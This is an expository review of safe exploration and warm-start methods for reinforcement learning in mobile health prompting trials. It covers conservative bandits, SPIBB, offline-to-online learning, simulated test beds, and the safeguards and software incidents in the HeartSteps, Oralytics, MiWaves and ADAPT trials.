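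Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turned "no worse than a baseline" into a rule that the algorithm can check before every decision. Their example is a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. If $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the default action, $\mu_{A_s}$ that of the action chosen at decision $s$, and $\alpha$ the permitted loss, the constraint is

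$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{A_s}\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

The difference between the two sides is a budget. Each default action adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and a poor exploratory action reduces it. Before exploring, the algorithm calculates the lowest plausible budget after the exploratory action. If this is negative, it takes the default action instead.

Suppose a team knows the baseline's average reward, permits a loss of 10% and assumes that an untested action could earn nothing. If the algorithm has taken only baseline actions so far, it may explore at decision $t$ when

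$$(t-1)\mu_0+0\ge0.9\,t\,\mu_0,$$

which first holds at $t=10$. With five decisions a day, that is the last decision of the second day. Exploring uses up the whole budget in this worst case, so the next opportunity is decision 20, and the first week contains three exploratory actions among its 35 decisions.

Earlier data can shorten the wait before the algorithm may explore. If a team can guarantee that an untested action earns at least half of the baseline reward, the algorithm may explore at decision 5, or from the start if the guarantee is 90%. However, an error in the guarantee also invalidates the safety constraint.

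The rule is slow when rewards are noisy. Wu and colleagues simulated average rewards of 0.5 for the default and 0.6 for the best alternative, with noise of standard deviation 1. That difference is about the size of a typical prompt effect. With the tighter of their two formulas for confidence limits and a 5% error rate, the lower limit for the better action stays at zero until the algorithm has tried it about 24 times. At one try in ten, this takes 240 decisions, or 48 days. A 90-day trial has 450 decisions, and the action needs about 415 tries before its lower limit reaches 90% of the baseline and it no longer depends on a saved budget.

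Some of the regret added by the constraint is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that meets the constraint has regret at least proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, so halving the permitted loss can double this part of the regret. Their algorithm comes close to that minimum and does much better than the obvious alternative, which follows the default until it has accumulated enough permitted loss to explore freely for the rest of the trial.

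Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extended the idea to settings where both the rewards and the baseline policy's actions depend on the situation. In simulations with 100 actions, their algorithm never violated the constraint, while an ordinary optimistic algorithm violated it in many of the first 1,000 rounds. They also prove a fixed limit on how many times the algorithm returns to the baseline, however long it runs. But with four variables, a permitted loss of 10% and plausible values for the other quantities, that limit exceeds ten million decisions, so it is no practical use for a prompting trial.

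### What the cumulative constraint leaves out

A limit on lost reward may not protect people from bad prompts. V1's walking suggestions added an average of 59 steps, or 24%, which implies a baseline of about 250 steps per half hour without a suggestion. If every prompt lowered someone's count by 20 steps, she would lose only 8%. An app could therefore prompt her at every opportunity without breaking a 10% limit, because the baseline includes all the steps she would have taken anyway. A team concerned about burden would need to include burden in the reward or set a much smaller permitted loss.

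The cumulative constraint also lets an algorithm take more bad actions in a row the longer it has followed the baseline. After eight weeks of baseline actions, it could take 31 worthless actions in a row, six days' worth, and still meet a 10% limit. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) prevents this by requiring every action to have an expected reward of at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's. Under this rule, an app that can only prompt or stay silent could never try an action that might be worthless.

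Randomization lets the app explore within the limit if the team applies the limit to expected reward. An app that follows the baseline with probability 0.9 and explores with probability 0.1 has an expected reward of at least 90% of the baseline's at every decision, even if the exploratory action yields no reward. Randomization also produces the known action probabilities needed for later analyses. However, a participant who receives the exploratory action at her first decision may lose the whole reward for that decision, which would put her own total below the limit even though the average meets it.

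Some researchers constrain the actual rewards instead of their averages. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) recommends this for settings where larger losses are unacceptable, such as health care. With noisy step counts, though, the baseline itself may fall short. If the noise is twice as large as the baseline's average reward, a participant has a 44% chance of being more than 10% below the expected total after ten baseline decisions. Stricter limits on exploration can't prevent this shortfall, because it occurs without any exploration.

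Changes in people over time create another difficulty, because the main algorithms assume that each action's average reward stays fixed in a given situation. Wu and colleagues also offer a version for rewards that change arbitrarily, but it still assumes a default action with a constant reward, and a person's walking without prompts may vary with illness or the season. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions affect later states, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. For example, someone tired by extra prompts may respond worse to the old policy than if the app had never stopped using it.

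### Testing a policy before using it

Conservative bandits check each decision as it comes up. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) instead test a whole policy on stored data before anyone uses it. The trial team chooses a minimum performance and an error rate $\delta$. The algorithm returns either a new policy or "no solution found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$.

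The procedure splits the data. It searches one-fifth of the records for the most promising policy and uses the rest for a single test. Without the split, a search through many policies would tend to pick one that had merely been lucky in those records. The test estimates how the new policy would have performed by multiplying each recorded return by

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A_t\mid S_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A_t\mid S_t)}.$$

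This weight is large when the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to choose the recorded actions. The new policy passes if a lower confidence limit on the weighted average exceeds the minimum.

The unit of data here is a trajectory, which is one complete run. On a standard simulated task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the strictest version of the test found an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with an extra step to prevent overfitting. A version that uses an approximate confidence limit needed as few as 50. In a prompting trial, each participant's whole stay is one trajectory, so V1 provides 37.

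Long trajectories make the shortage much worse because the weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision. Suppose the old policy prompted with probability 0.5 and the new one would with probability 0.7. If rewards vary independently of the weights, the variation in the weights multiplies the number of people required by about 2 for one-day trajectories, 180 for one-week trajectories, and more than ten trillion for V1's 210 decisions. A team could treat V1 as 1,554 separate person-days, but days from the same person are not independent, and the analysis would miss any effect that lasts overnight.

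The guarantee also assumes that the process producing the data stays the same. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that it is only approximate if that process changes, so a new population or a different wristband weakens it. The guarantee concerns average performance, so a policy can pass while making a minority worse off.

Repeated testing is another problem for an algorithm that updates every week. The 2015 paper sets too low an upper bound on the chance of at least one error over several updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound to $\min(1, k\delta)$ for $k$ updates, where $\delta$ is the error rate of each update. For twelve weekly updates at 5% each, the chance of at least one error is therefore at most 60%. Keeping that bound below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.4% per update, which takes even more data.

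### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method, SPIBB, that decides separately for each action in each state whether to depart from the old policy, rather than accepting or rejecting a new policy as a whole. The method counts how often each action occurs in each state in the data. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for that action. Among the remaining actions, it chooses whichever looks best in a model fitted to the data.

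For example, an earlier trial might contain 200 prompts and 200 decisions without a prompt on mild evenings, but only six prompts on freezing mornings. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB would change the policy on mild evenings and keep it unchanged on freezing mornings. When there are only two actions and either has too few records, SPIBB keeps the probabilities of both unchanged, because they must add up to 1.

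Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on small simulated problems, generating a new dataset and training a new policy 100,000 times. They compared algorithms on average and over the worst 1% of runs, where careless learning from small datasets does the most damage. SPIBB did better than earlier methods on both measures. A looser variant, which can also reduce the probability of a rare action that looks bad, has no safety guarantee but was even safer in the experiments.

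The threshold that the theory requires is far beyond any health trial. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges the SPIBB guarantee to give the number of records needed for each pair of state and action:

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\zeta$ is the permitted loss, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With eight states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a permitted loss of 10% of $V_{\max}$ and a 5% error rate, each state-action pair needs about 3.8 million records. With a discount factor of zero, each pair still needs about 38,000, while V1 has 7,770 records in total. Teams can use simulation to choose a much lower threshold, as Laroche and colleagues did. The method is then still a sensible precaution, but it doesn't provide a useful guarantee.

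A high count of old records does not show that they apply to new people. SPIBB would rely on thousands of records from healthy adults even if people with hypertension responded differently. Where there are few records, it falls back on V1's policy. V1 sent prompts at random, so SPIBB would do the same in the situations the team understands least. A team that would rather send no prompts or use an expert rule in those situations has to supply that fallback separately, and the theorem does not cover it.

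### Pessimism and optimism at the start

Old data leave some actions better understood than others. An optimistic algorithm such as UCB picks the action with the highest upper confidence limit, so it tries uncertain actions early, while a pessimistic one such as LCB picks the action with the highest lower limit and avoids them. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) analyzed when each works better in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*.

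Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the old data contain 800 decisions without a prompt and 50 with one. The table uses their formula, with limits that should have a 95% probability of holding throughout 450 new decisions.

| Action | Old average | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Prompt | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

The optimistic algorithm starts by prompting. If the average result stays at 0.45, it sends about 255 prompts in a row, over 51 days, before the upper limit for prompts falls to 0.58. The pessimistic algorithm never sends a prompt, so even if prompts actually averaged 0.6, it would collect no data showing this.

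Sentenac and colleagues find that pessimism does better when the new period is much shorter than the old dataset and the old data cover the actions unevenly, while optimism does better over long periods. Optimism also has stronger guarantees at every length if the old data cover all actions equally, because the algorithm then doesn't favor any action merely because it is rare in the data. Balanced randomization in the first trial therefore makes optimistic exploration in the next trial less wasteful.

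For a prompting trial, it is not clear whether the length to consider is the number of decisions for one participant or for all of them. One participant has at most 450 decisions, far fewer than the 7,770 in V1, which favors pessimism, while an algorithm that pools 100 participants has up to 45,000, which favors optimism. The pooled algorithm can make up for its losses from early exploration, but those losses fall on the first participants, who may leave before they benefit.

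Their own algorithm, OTO, uses a budget similar to the one in conservative bandits to switch between the two approaches. It explores optimistically when the budget allows and otherwise takes the pessimistic action. Its guarantee limits the loss relative to the old policy, but with the data in the table and a cautious setting, that limit is about 42% of the old policy's reward. The typical loss could be much smaller, but a team could not promise participants that it would be.

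*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) adapted the approach to actions that share a linear reward model, so that a result for one action also gives information about similar actions. In a simulation with 100 actions, the 100 old records covered only ten poor actions. With 1,000 decisions to make, the algorithm stayed close to the pessimistic policy. With 8,000, it moved on to exploring, and its regret became similar to the optimistic algorithm's. When the old data included the best action, pure pessimism did best.

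Both algorithms assume that the old and new rewards have the same averages, and Chandak and colleagues list handling a shift between them as future work. If the averages do shift, pessimism can preserve a policy that no longer fits, as it did for the simulated robots that adapted poorly after conditions changed. Both algorithms also choose actions without randomizing, which is unacceptable in most health trials. A team that uses Thompson sampling can be mildly pessimistic by lowering the prior mean for prompts in poorly covered situations. The app then prompts less often there at first but still collects data on both actions.

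### Harm that appears only as dropout

Gazi and colleagues name harm, burden and disengagement as the risks that limit exploration with people. The methods above control reward, so they protect against disengagement only if the reward includes it. Suppose an exploratory policy causes 20 of 100 participants to leave, while the other 80 walk 10% more than under the baseline. The policy looks like an improvement among the remaining participants. But if the team records a reward of zero for those who left, the total for all 100 is 12% below the baseline, which exceeds a 10% limit on losses.

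Recording zeros makes the loss visible but doesn't show which prompts caused it. Someone may delete the app on day 11 because annoyance built up over a week, but a bandit would attribute the loss only to the last decision. The zeros also overstate the damage if that person keeps walking without the app.

Recent work in robotics tries to prevent failures by predicting them. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a robot continues learning from a pretrained policy, but a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the predicted risk of the next action exceeds a threshold. A prompting app might do the equivalent by sending no prompts for a few days when someone seems likely to drop out. However, researchers can train the robot's predictor on many failures by the same robot, whereas a participant usually drops out only once. Seven of V1's 44 participants did not complete the study, far too few to learn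 which patterns of prompting precede dropout.

People's judgments could supply evidence sooner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a method that learns a safety limit from stored preferences, then refines it with a smaller number of new judgments during use. In simulated tasks, this refinement improved compliance with the limit. A health team could similarly ask participants which of two notification schedules they would tolerate, although their answers may not predict when they leave.

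Even a trial that compares dropout directly would need about 350 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 40%. Most prompting trials are much smaller, so a team can't conclude that its exploration was safe just because dropout didn't differ significantly between groups.

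## Testing the starting policy in simulation

A real prompting trial is usually too small to show whether a starting policy drives people away, but a simulated trial can have thousands of participants without bothering any real people. Simulation is also a team's last chance to change the algorithm freely, because, as Trella and colleagues point out, altering the algorithm of a preregistered clinical trial after it starts can jeopardize the trial's validity. They recommend running every candidate algorithm before the trial in a test bed, a set of simulated populations that differ in ways the real one might.

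### Building simulated participants

Teams usually create one simulated person for each participant in the earlier trial. They fit a model of that participant's reward in each situation, with and without a prompt, and add noise like that in the real data. *Personalized HeartSteps* replays the situations from the earlier trial, so each simulated person goes through the same locations, temperatures, unavailable periods and unexplained ups and downs in step count as one V1 participant did over 42 days. The designers repeated randomly chosen days to fill 90 days. Replay preserves real habits, such as being unavailable most mornings, but a simulated person never meets a situation that the real participant didn't meet in those 42 days.

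Trella and colleagues advise checking that simulated rewards match the real ones in average and in variation between and within people. The team then builds variants of the simulation in which people differ more, respond less over the weeks or have noisier rewards. To test a warm start, the variants should include prompts that help a lot, do nothing or do harm, and burden that ranges from none to severe. For each simulated person, the team also recalculates the prior without that person's data. Otherwise the algorithm would start with information about that person that it couldn't have about a real new participant.

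None of the three published tests described below lets simulated people quit, so a team has to add dropout itself. One way is to give each person a daily probability of leaving,

$$\Pr(\text{leaves on day } d)=\sigma(h_0+h_1 n_d),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $n_d$ is the number of unhelpful prompts in the past seven days. A constant daily risk of about 3% would reproduce the Drink Less figure of half the users disengaging within 22 days. Nobody has measured $h_1$, so the team should try several values, including zero. If each unhelpful prompt raised the odds of leaving by 5%, then 17 of them in a week would raise a daily risk of 3% to about 7%.

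The team then runs every starting policy on the same simulated people with the same random numbers, so that chance affects them all equally. To isolate the effect of the warm start, the team compares the learning algorithm with and without the earlier trial's information and changes nothing else. It also runs a policy that sends prompts at random throughout, to test whether learning helps at all, and one that never sends prompts, to test whether prompting helps.

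### Measuring harm in the first week

Trella and colleagues suggest calculating the average reward up to several points in the trial:

$$\bar R(t_0)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{t_0}\sum_{t=1}^{t_0}R_{i,t}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of people. With five decisions a day, $t_0=35$ gives the first-week reward. They also suggest reporting the 25th percentile of people's average rewards, to show how the worst-off people fare. This percentile doesn't show whether prompts caused early harm, because someone who hardly walks will be in the bottom quarter under any policy. A simulation can run the same person again without prompts, so a team can rank people by how much the starting policy changed their reward. The team can also count the prompts that had no benefit, because the simulator contains each person's true response.

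The next table applies these measures to the invented example from earlier sections. The prior has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the warm start sends a prompt with probability 0.69. True effects vary between people, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. For simplicity, the sending probability stays the same all week, and prompts have no delayed effects.

| Start | True average effect | Average first-week gain over never sending | Prompts without benefit, per person | Change for the person at the 10th percentile |
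|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.25 | 6.1 | 7.5 | −9.5 |
| Random | 0.25 | 4.4 | 5.4 | −6.8 |
| Warm | 0 | 0 | 12.1 | −15.5 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | −11.2 |
| Never send | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when the earlier trial estimated the average effect correctly, the warm start sends more useless prompts than the random start and does more harm to the person at the 10th percentile, because it gives everyone the same high sending probability. A team that looked only at average reward would miss this. Never sending prompts does no harm, but it also produces no gain and no data on their effects.

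### The HeartSteps cross-validation

The HeartSteps V2 team tested its algorithm by three-fold cross-validation. They divided V1's 37 participants into three groups, treated two as the earlier trial, and used the data from those two to calculate the prior, the noise variance and the settings for delayed effects. They then simulated the people in the third group as new participants. Over three rounds, each person was a new participant once, with a prior calculated only from other people's data.

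The designers ran the V2 algorithm 96 times for each person and compared it with a standard Thompson sampling bandit. V2 earned a higher average total reward for 29 of the 37 people. The average gain was 29.753 over 450 decision times, or about 0.066 per decision. The reward is the logarithm of the step count, so if the logarithm is natural, this gain corresponds to roughly 7% more steps in a typical half hour.

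This result provides no evidence about the warm start, because both algorithms had priors from the same two groups. They also had the same limits on the sending probability. Only the V2 algorithm accounts for delayed effects, which probably explains most of the gain. Its protection against a wrong model of baseline walking should have mattered less, because the simulated rewards followed the linear form that both algorithms assumed.

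The count of 29 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone in a test group had the same coefficients for the effect of a suggestion, which the designers estimated from that group's 12 or 13 members. The simulated people differed in their circumstances and noise, but the test included only three versions of how people respond. It therefore can't show what happens to someone who responds differently from the rest of their group. The designers also did not report rerunning the V2 algorithm with a nearly flat prior, which would have isolated the effect of the warm start, or any runs with random sending or no sending.

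### reBandit's 15 environments

Ghosh and colleagues tested reBandit, the MiWaves algorithm, in more varied conditions. They fitted a separate model to each of the 42 SARA users, with 12 variables and at most 30 days of data per person. They overfitted these models so that the simulated people would reproduce the noise in the data as well as the patterns. Messages had little effect in SARA, so the team added environments with larger effects. They also added habituation, in which the messages from the last six decision times lower a person's engagement. They combined three effect sizes with five patterns of habituation to make 15 environments.

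In each environment, they simulated 500 trials of 120 people, with 60 decisions per person. They compared reBandit with a fully pooled learner and with random sending at a probability of 0.5. The table gives the average total reward per person, out of a possible 180, in four of the environments.

| Message effect | Habituation | reBandit | Pooled learner | Random sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
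| Minimal | Strong, in everyone | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |
| High | None | 132.3 | 132.2 | 131.1 |
| High | Strong, in everyone | 121.2 | 121.2 | 115.4 |

reBandit outperformed random sending in every environment, by less than 1% without habituation and by 5 to 8% when everyone habituated strongly. Some of the larger gain may come simply from sending fewer messages. Both learners send with probability 0.3 when they estimate an effect of exactly zero, while the random policy always sends with probability 0.5. A policy that always sent with probability 0.3 would have shown how much of the gain came from learning.

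These simulations don't isolate the effect of the warm start either. The pooled learner appears to have the same SARA-based prior as reBandit, which sets the expected effect of every message to zero. The team also built the prior and the simulated people from the same 42 users, without holding anyone out. Ghosh and colleagues note that their way of adding larger effects makes the immediate effect of a message zero or positive for everyone. The environments with these larger effects therefore can't show how quickly the algorithm would stop messaging someone whom messages immediately harm.

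### ADAPT's simulated trials

For ADAPT, Liu and colleagues started with 43 people who had completed the earlier 12-week trial by July 26, 2026. They excluded eight with too little wristband or survey data. They excluded another seven whose weekly scores for how they felt about being active were already close to the maximum, because the intervention is meant for people with room to improve. That left 28, two of whom had answered only one of 11 weekly surveys. Because all 28 had completed the trial, the simulator has no model of people who quit, as some might after a bad start.

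In the simulator, a suggestion can raise the weekly score at the end of that week by increasing steps and improving how people expect their next activity to feel. It can also lower the score a week later by reducing app use, wristband wear and survey completion, which makes the app seem less useful. When the team replayed the suggestions each participant had actually received, the simulator's 95% ranges contained between 90% and 98% of the real measurements, depending on the variable. That is good agreement, but the team had fitted the simulator to the same measurements. The effect of a suggestion is also small compared with ordinary variation, so a simulator with the wrong effect could pass this check.

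For each simulated trial, Liu and colleagues drew 75 people from the 28 models, with repeats, and followed them for 36 weeks. They ran 200 such trials for each policy at each of three effect sizes. They defined the effect size for one person as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{total score, near-optimal policy}]-\mathbb{E}[\text{total score, never sending}]}{\text{standard deviation of total score, never sending}}$$

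and averaged it over the 28 models. The fitted simulator gave 0.479. The team strengthened the burden of suggestions to get 0.275 and strengthened their benefits to get 0.813.

They compared five versions of the learning algorithm, listed in the table, against a policy that sends at random with a probability of 0.5. They measured each policy's total score relative to never sending. The discount factor applies to each week, so a factor of 0.5 gives little weight to anything more than two weeks ahead.

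| Version | Result | Average sending probability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, discount factor 0.9 | Indistinguishable from random sending at all three effect sizes | About 0.5 in the morning and afternoon |
| Standard, discount factor 0.5 | Worse than with 0.9 | About 0.5 in the morning, 0.42 in the afternoon |
| Separate estimate of each week's value | No better than standard, slightly worse when the effect was weak | Not reported |
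| Extra reward when the app seems more useful | Indistinguishable from random sending at all three effect sizes | Not reported |
| Extra reward, with the weekly reward redistributed among decisions | Better than random sending, slightly at the two smaller effect sizes and clearly at the largest | About 0.53 in the morning and 0.47 in the afternoon at the two larger effect sizes |

### Why standard learning did no better than chance

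The warm start in these tests gave the algorithm no initial preference for or against sending a suggestion. For each simulated person, Liu and colleagues calculated a prior for the Q-function from the other 27 participants, then set its mean to zero and multiplied its variance by ten. The probability of sending therefore started near 0.5, regardless of what the earlier trial had found about when suggestions help. The team plans to use priors from all eligible participants in the real trial, but if it also sets the mean to zero, the first personalized decisions will be close to random.

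The algorithm then had very little data to learn a preference from. Its Q-function has 27 coefficients, 11 of which describe the effect of a suggestion. One person provides at most 36 weekly scores, each reflecting 12 decisions. Some scores are missing, and the algorithm has to estimate others from a three-question survey.

The effect is also small compared with the variation in a person's total score. Suppose someone could go through the 36 weeks twice, once with the near-optimal policy and once without suggestions. If totals are normally distributed and vary equally under both policies, the near-optimal policy would produce the higher total only 63% of the time at an effect size of 0.479, and 72% of the time at 0.813. The algorithm has to distinguish between policies that are much more alike than these two, and it has only one run per person. It performed like random sending because its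 average sending probability barely moved from 0.5.

The successful version replaces the single weekly reward with 12 smaller ones. It first estimates how much each decision contributed to steps, expected feelings, wristband wear and survey completion. It then finds weights $\eta$ for which the 12 decisions' predicted rewards add up to roughly the weekly reward $R_{w+1}$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{12}\chi_{w,k}^\top\eta\approx R_{w+1}.$$

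The list $\chi_{w,k}$ contains the person's situation at decision $k$ of week $w$, the estimated contributions of that decision, and her app use after it. Each term in the sum becomes the reward for one decision. If morning suggestions lead to more steps, and weeks with more steps end with better scores, morning suggestions receive higher rewards.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with one simulated participant, for whom a morning suggestion improved expected feelings by 0.047 on the model's scale and an afternoon suggestion by only 0.007. By the end of the study, the redistributing version sent morning suggestions with a probability of about 0.71 and afternoon ones with a probability near 0.5. The standard version used nearly the same probability for both.

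Information from the earlier trial may have produced part of this gain. The team reset the mean of the Q-function's prior to zero but kept the trial-based mean for $\eta$. The only version that beat random sending was therefore also the only one whose rewards for individual decisions drew on the earlier trial. The study did not test redistribution with a zero mean for $\eta$, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from redistribution and how much from the trial information.

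The simulator also suits this version. Its designers built in their expectation that more steps and better feelings would raise the weekly score, and they created the largest effect size by strengthening the same pathway. If extra steps do little for how real patients feel about activity, redistribution will credit the wrong decisions.

Liu and colleagues chose the redistributing version for the real trial, which will still send suggestions with probability 0.5 in the first week. All the learning algorithms in the simulation started with the same random week, so the results can't show whether a warm start would improve it. The team judged the policies by the average total over 36 weeks and did not report separate scores for the early weeks or the worst-off participants.

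### When one small trial supplies both the prior and the simulator

A chance error in the earlier trial can make a warm start look good in simulation. Suppose that prompts have no average effect, but a trial with 37 people produces an estimate of 0.08 standard deviations of the reward, about two standard errors above zero. A prior from this trial favors prompting, and people in a simulator fitted to the same trial also walk more when prompted. If the warm start raises the sending probability from 0.5 to 0.8, it sends 135 more prompts over 90 days, and the simulation shows a total gain of about 11 standard deviations per person, although the real gain is zero. Simulating more trials narrows the error bars around 11 but doesn't move the estimate closer to zero.

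ADAPT's error bars have the same limitation. The 200 trials contain 15,000 simulated participants per policy, but all are copies of 28 people. The error bars reflect randomness in the simulation but not uncertainty about whether those 28 people resemble future patients.

Leaving each person out of her own prior solves only part of the problem. If the whole sample happened to respond unusually well, a prior built from the remaining participants has the same bias. In ADAPT, the prior and the simulator also overlap because Liu and colleagues fitted the models of steps, feelings and weekly scores to all 28 people together, which pulls each person's estimates toward the group. Each simulated person therefore partly reflects the other 27, whose data also produced her prior, and fits that prior better than a real newcomer would. The HeartSteps test avoided this overlap because different people supplied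 the prior and the simulator. But all of them came from one trial with one wristband, so the test did not include a change like the one from V1 to V2.

Using separate datasets for the prior and the simulator, as the Oralytics team did, is safer. A team with only one trial can instead run the simulation with many values of the effect that are compatible with the data. In the example above, those values run from about 0 to 0.16, and the team should add negative values in case the new population responds differently. The team can also remove a pathway that the algorithm assumes, such as the one from steps to feelings, from the simulator.

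ADAPT's tests included some mismatch between the priors and the simulated effects, because Liu and colleagues kept the priors unchanged when they altered the effect size. But the Q-function's prior was centered on no effect, so the tests couldn't show how badly the policy performs when its prior predicts a benefit that doesn't exist. To measure this, a team would combine a prior that favors prompting with simulated people whom prompts harm, and count how many prompts each person receives before the sending probability falls to its minimum or the person leaves.

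## The first weeks with participants: safeguards and trial results

In a real trial, participants travel across time zones, stop opening the app or are in class when a message arrives, and the server that runs the algorithm sometimes crashes. Simulations leave out most of these problems, so trial teams pair the starting policy with safeguards that work the same way whether or not the prior is right. The table gives the main settings in three trials that started from a prior. These settings come from *Personalized HeartSteps* and *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024).

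| | HeartSteps V2 | Oralytics | MiWaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision times per person | 450 over 90 days | 140 over 70 days | 60 over 30 days |
| Limits on the sending probability | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Average number of prompts at the lower limit | 45 | 28 | 12 |
| Updates | Nightly | Weekly | Daily, and weekly for the variances |

### Limits, blocked times and first-day values

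The upper limit protects people from an overconfident prior, such as the narrow one in the earlier invented example. The lower limit keeps the app sending some prompts, so it can detect if someone starts to benefit.

Because of the limits on the sending probability, someone in Oralytics whom prompts never help still receives about 28 of them, and someone whom prompts always help misses at least a fifth of the possible prompts. Lowering the minimum probability reduces the number of useless prompts but slows learning, because an equally precise estimate of the effect needs about 1.8 times as many decisions at a probability of 0.1 as at 0.2.

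V2 blocked prompts while a participant was driving. This protects her completely if the sensor is right, but the app learns nothing about prompts at those moments. A block also covers only what a phone can detect. In *It felt more real*, Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues (2025) quote MiWaves participants who got messages during a meeting, a class or a busy time at work, none of which the algorithm had a variable for.

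On the first day, the algorithm also needs values for variables it hasn't observed yet. MiWaves codes recent cannabis use as 0 and no recent use as 1. Ghosh and colleagues set this variable to 1 for everyone's first decision, explaining that they expected participants to use cannabis regularly, but regular use should be coded as 0. The error probably made little difference, because under the prior the expected effect of a message was zero in either case. If the prior had favored messages only for people who had not recently used cannabis, the error would have changed everyone's first decision.

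### Randomized phases and update schedules

In ADAPT, Liu and colleagues limit the randomized phase to one week. Earlier health trials relied on such phases much more. According to *Personalized HeartSteps*, the studies before V2 started their algorithms using only data they collected themselves, even where a pilot or expert knowledge could have helped. In a 12-week weight-loss study by Evan Forman and colleagues, the system chose among three types of intervention twice a week and reserved 10 of its 24 decisions for exploration. If all 10 came first, they took up the first five weeks.

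Frequent updates let an algorithm respond sooner to a bad reaction, but they also give the software more chances to fail. Oralytics updated its policy on Sunday mornings, so a person who reacted badly from Monday on went through 12 more decisions before the algorithm could use her data to update its policy. MiWaves updated daily, and one of those updates crashed when the server ran out of memory. The algorithm kept using the previous day's estimates and updated the next day.

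Early updates can also fail for mathematical reasons. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and in the first days people respond to every prompt and never do the activity without one. An ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate of the prompt's effect. Gonzalez and colleagues use weakly informative priors partly to avoid this, since even a weak prior keeps the estimate finite, with or without data from an earlier trial.

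### Fallback schedules

A fallback is a procedure that the team specifies in advance for when the algorithm can't choose an action or update its estimates. Every morning, Oralytics created a schedule of prompts for each participant for the next 70 days and sent it to their phone. If the server failed, the phone used the last schedule it had received.

The first day of each schedule used the person's current situation. The rest of the first two weeks used the current policy, assuming that her brushing would stay the same and that she had not opened the app the day before. After that, the schedule sent prompts with probability 0.5. If the server could not construct this schedule, it made one that used a probability of 0.5 throughout. The algorithm stored faulty data but did not use them in its updates.

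These rules kept participants from going without prompts and spared the team from improvising changes to a registered trial, but they also partly undid the warm start. The only nonzero message effect in the Oralytics prior applied to people who had opened the app the day before, and the backup schedule was computed as if they hadn't. So the backup schedule favored neither action until the trial's own data changed the estimates.

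The phone fetched a new schedule only when the participant opened the app. If she stopped opening it, she received prompts at random from the third week on, whatever the algorithm had learned by then. The people most likely to drop out therefore got the least personalized treatment.

When the MiWaves algorithm failed to respond, the server that coordinated the app sent messages with probability 0.5 instead of following a stored schedule. This gives equal amounts of data on sending and not sending, but the probability is higher than the 0.3 the algorithm would use for a message with no effect. A team worried about burdening participants could choose a lower probability.

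### What went wrong in Oralytics and MiWaves

Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, sort problems into three levels. Red problems harm participants or make the data unusable, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalizing, and green ones only need to be documented so that analysts can account for them. A good fallback turns a red problem into a yellow one. The table lists the main incidents.

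| Incident | People affected | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics: algorithm's server down for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23 and 24 | Phones followed stored schedules |
| Oralytics: algorithm could not read its database, three times | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts with probability 0.5 |
| Oralytics: data on app use missing on eight days | 1 at a time | Algorithm left the data out of its updates |
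| Oralytics: coordinating server sent out blank schedules | Most participants | No scheduled prompts until a fix the next business day |
| MiWaves: algorithm not told that staff had removed fraudulent participants | Not reported | Some people got decisions meant for others, for up to a day |
| MiWaves: server short of memory, twice | Not reported | Coordinating server malfunctioned and the algorithm crashed |

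The stored schedules covered 94 person-days, or 1.7% of the Oralytics trial, based on the dates and numbers in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. They did not help with the blank schedules, which occurred because the coordinating server didn't wait long enough for the algorithm to produce everyone's schedule. The phones accepted the blank schedules, and clinical staff found the problem by looking at a dashboard. A separate fault caused the data of seven of the 79 participants to be saved incorrectly, and the researchers had to exclude them from later analyses.

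The MiWaves mix-up probably changed few sending probabilities because it happened on the first day, when everyone still had the same prior. A month later, the same fault could have given each person a policy the algorithm had learned from someone else's data.

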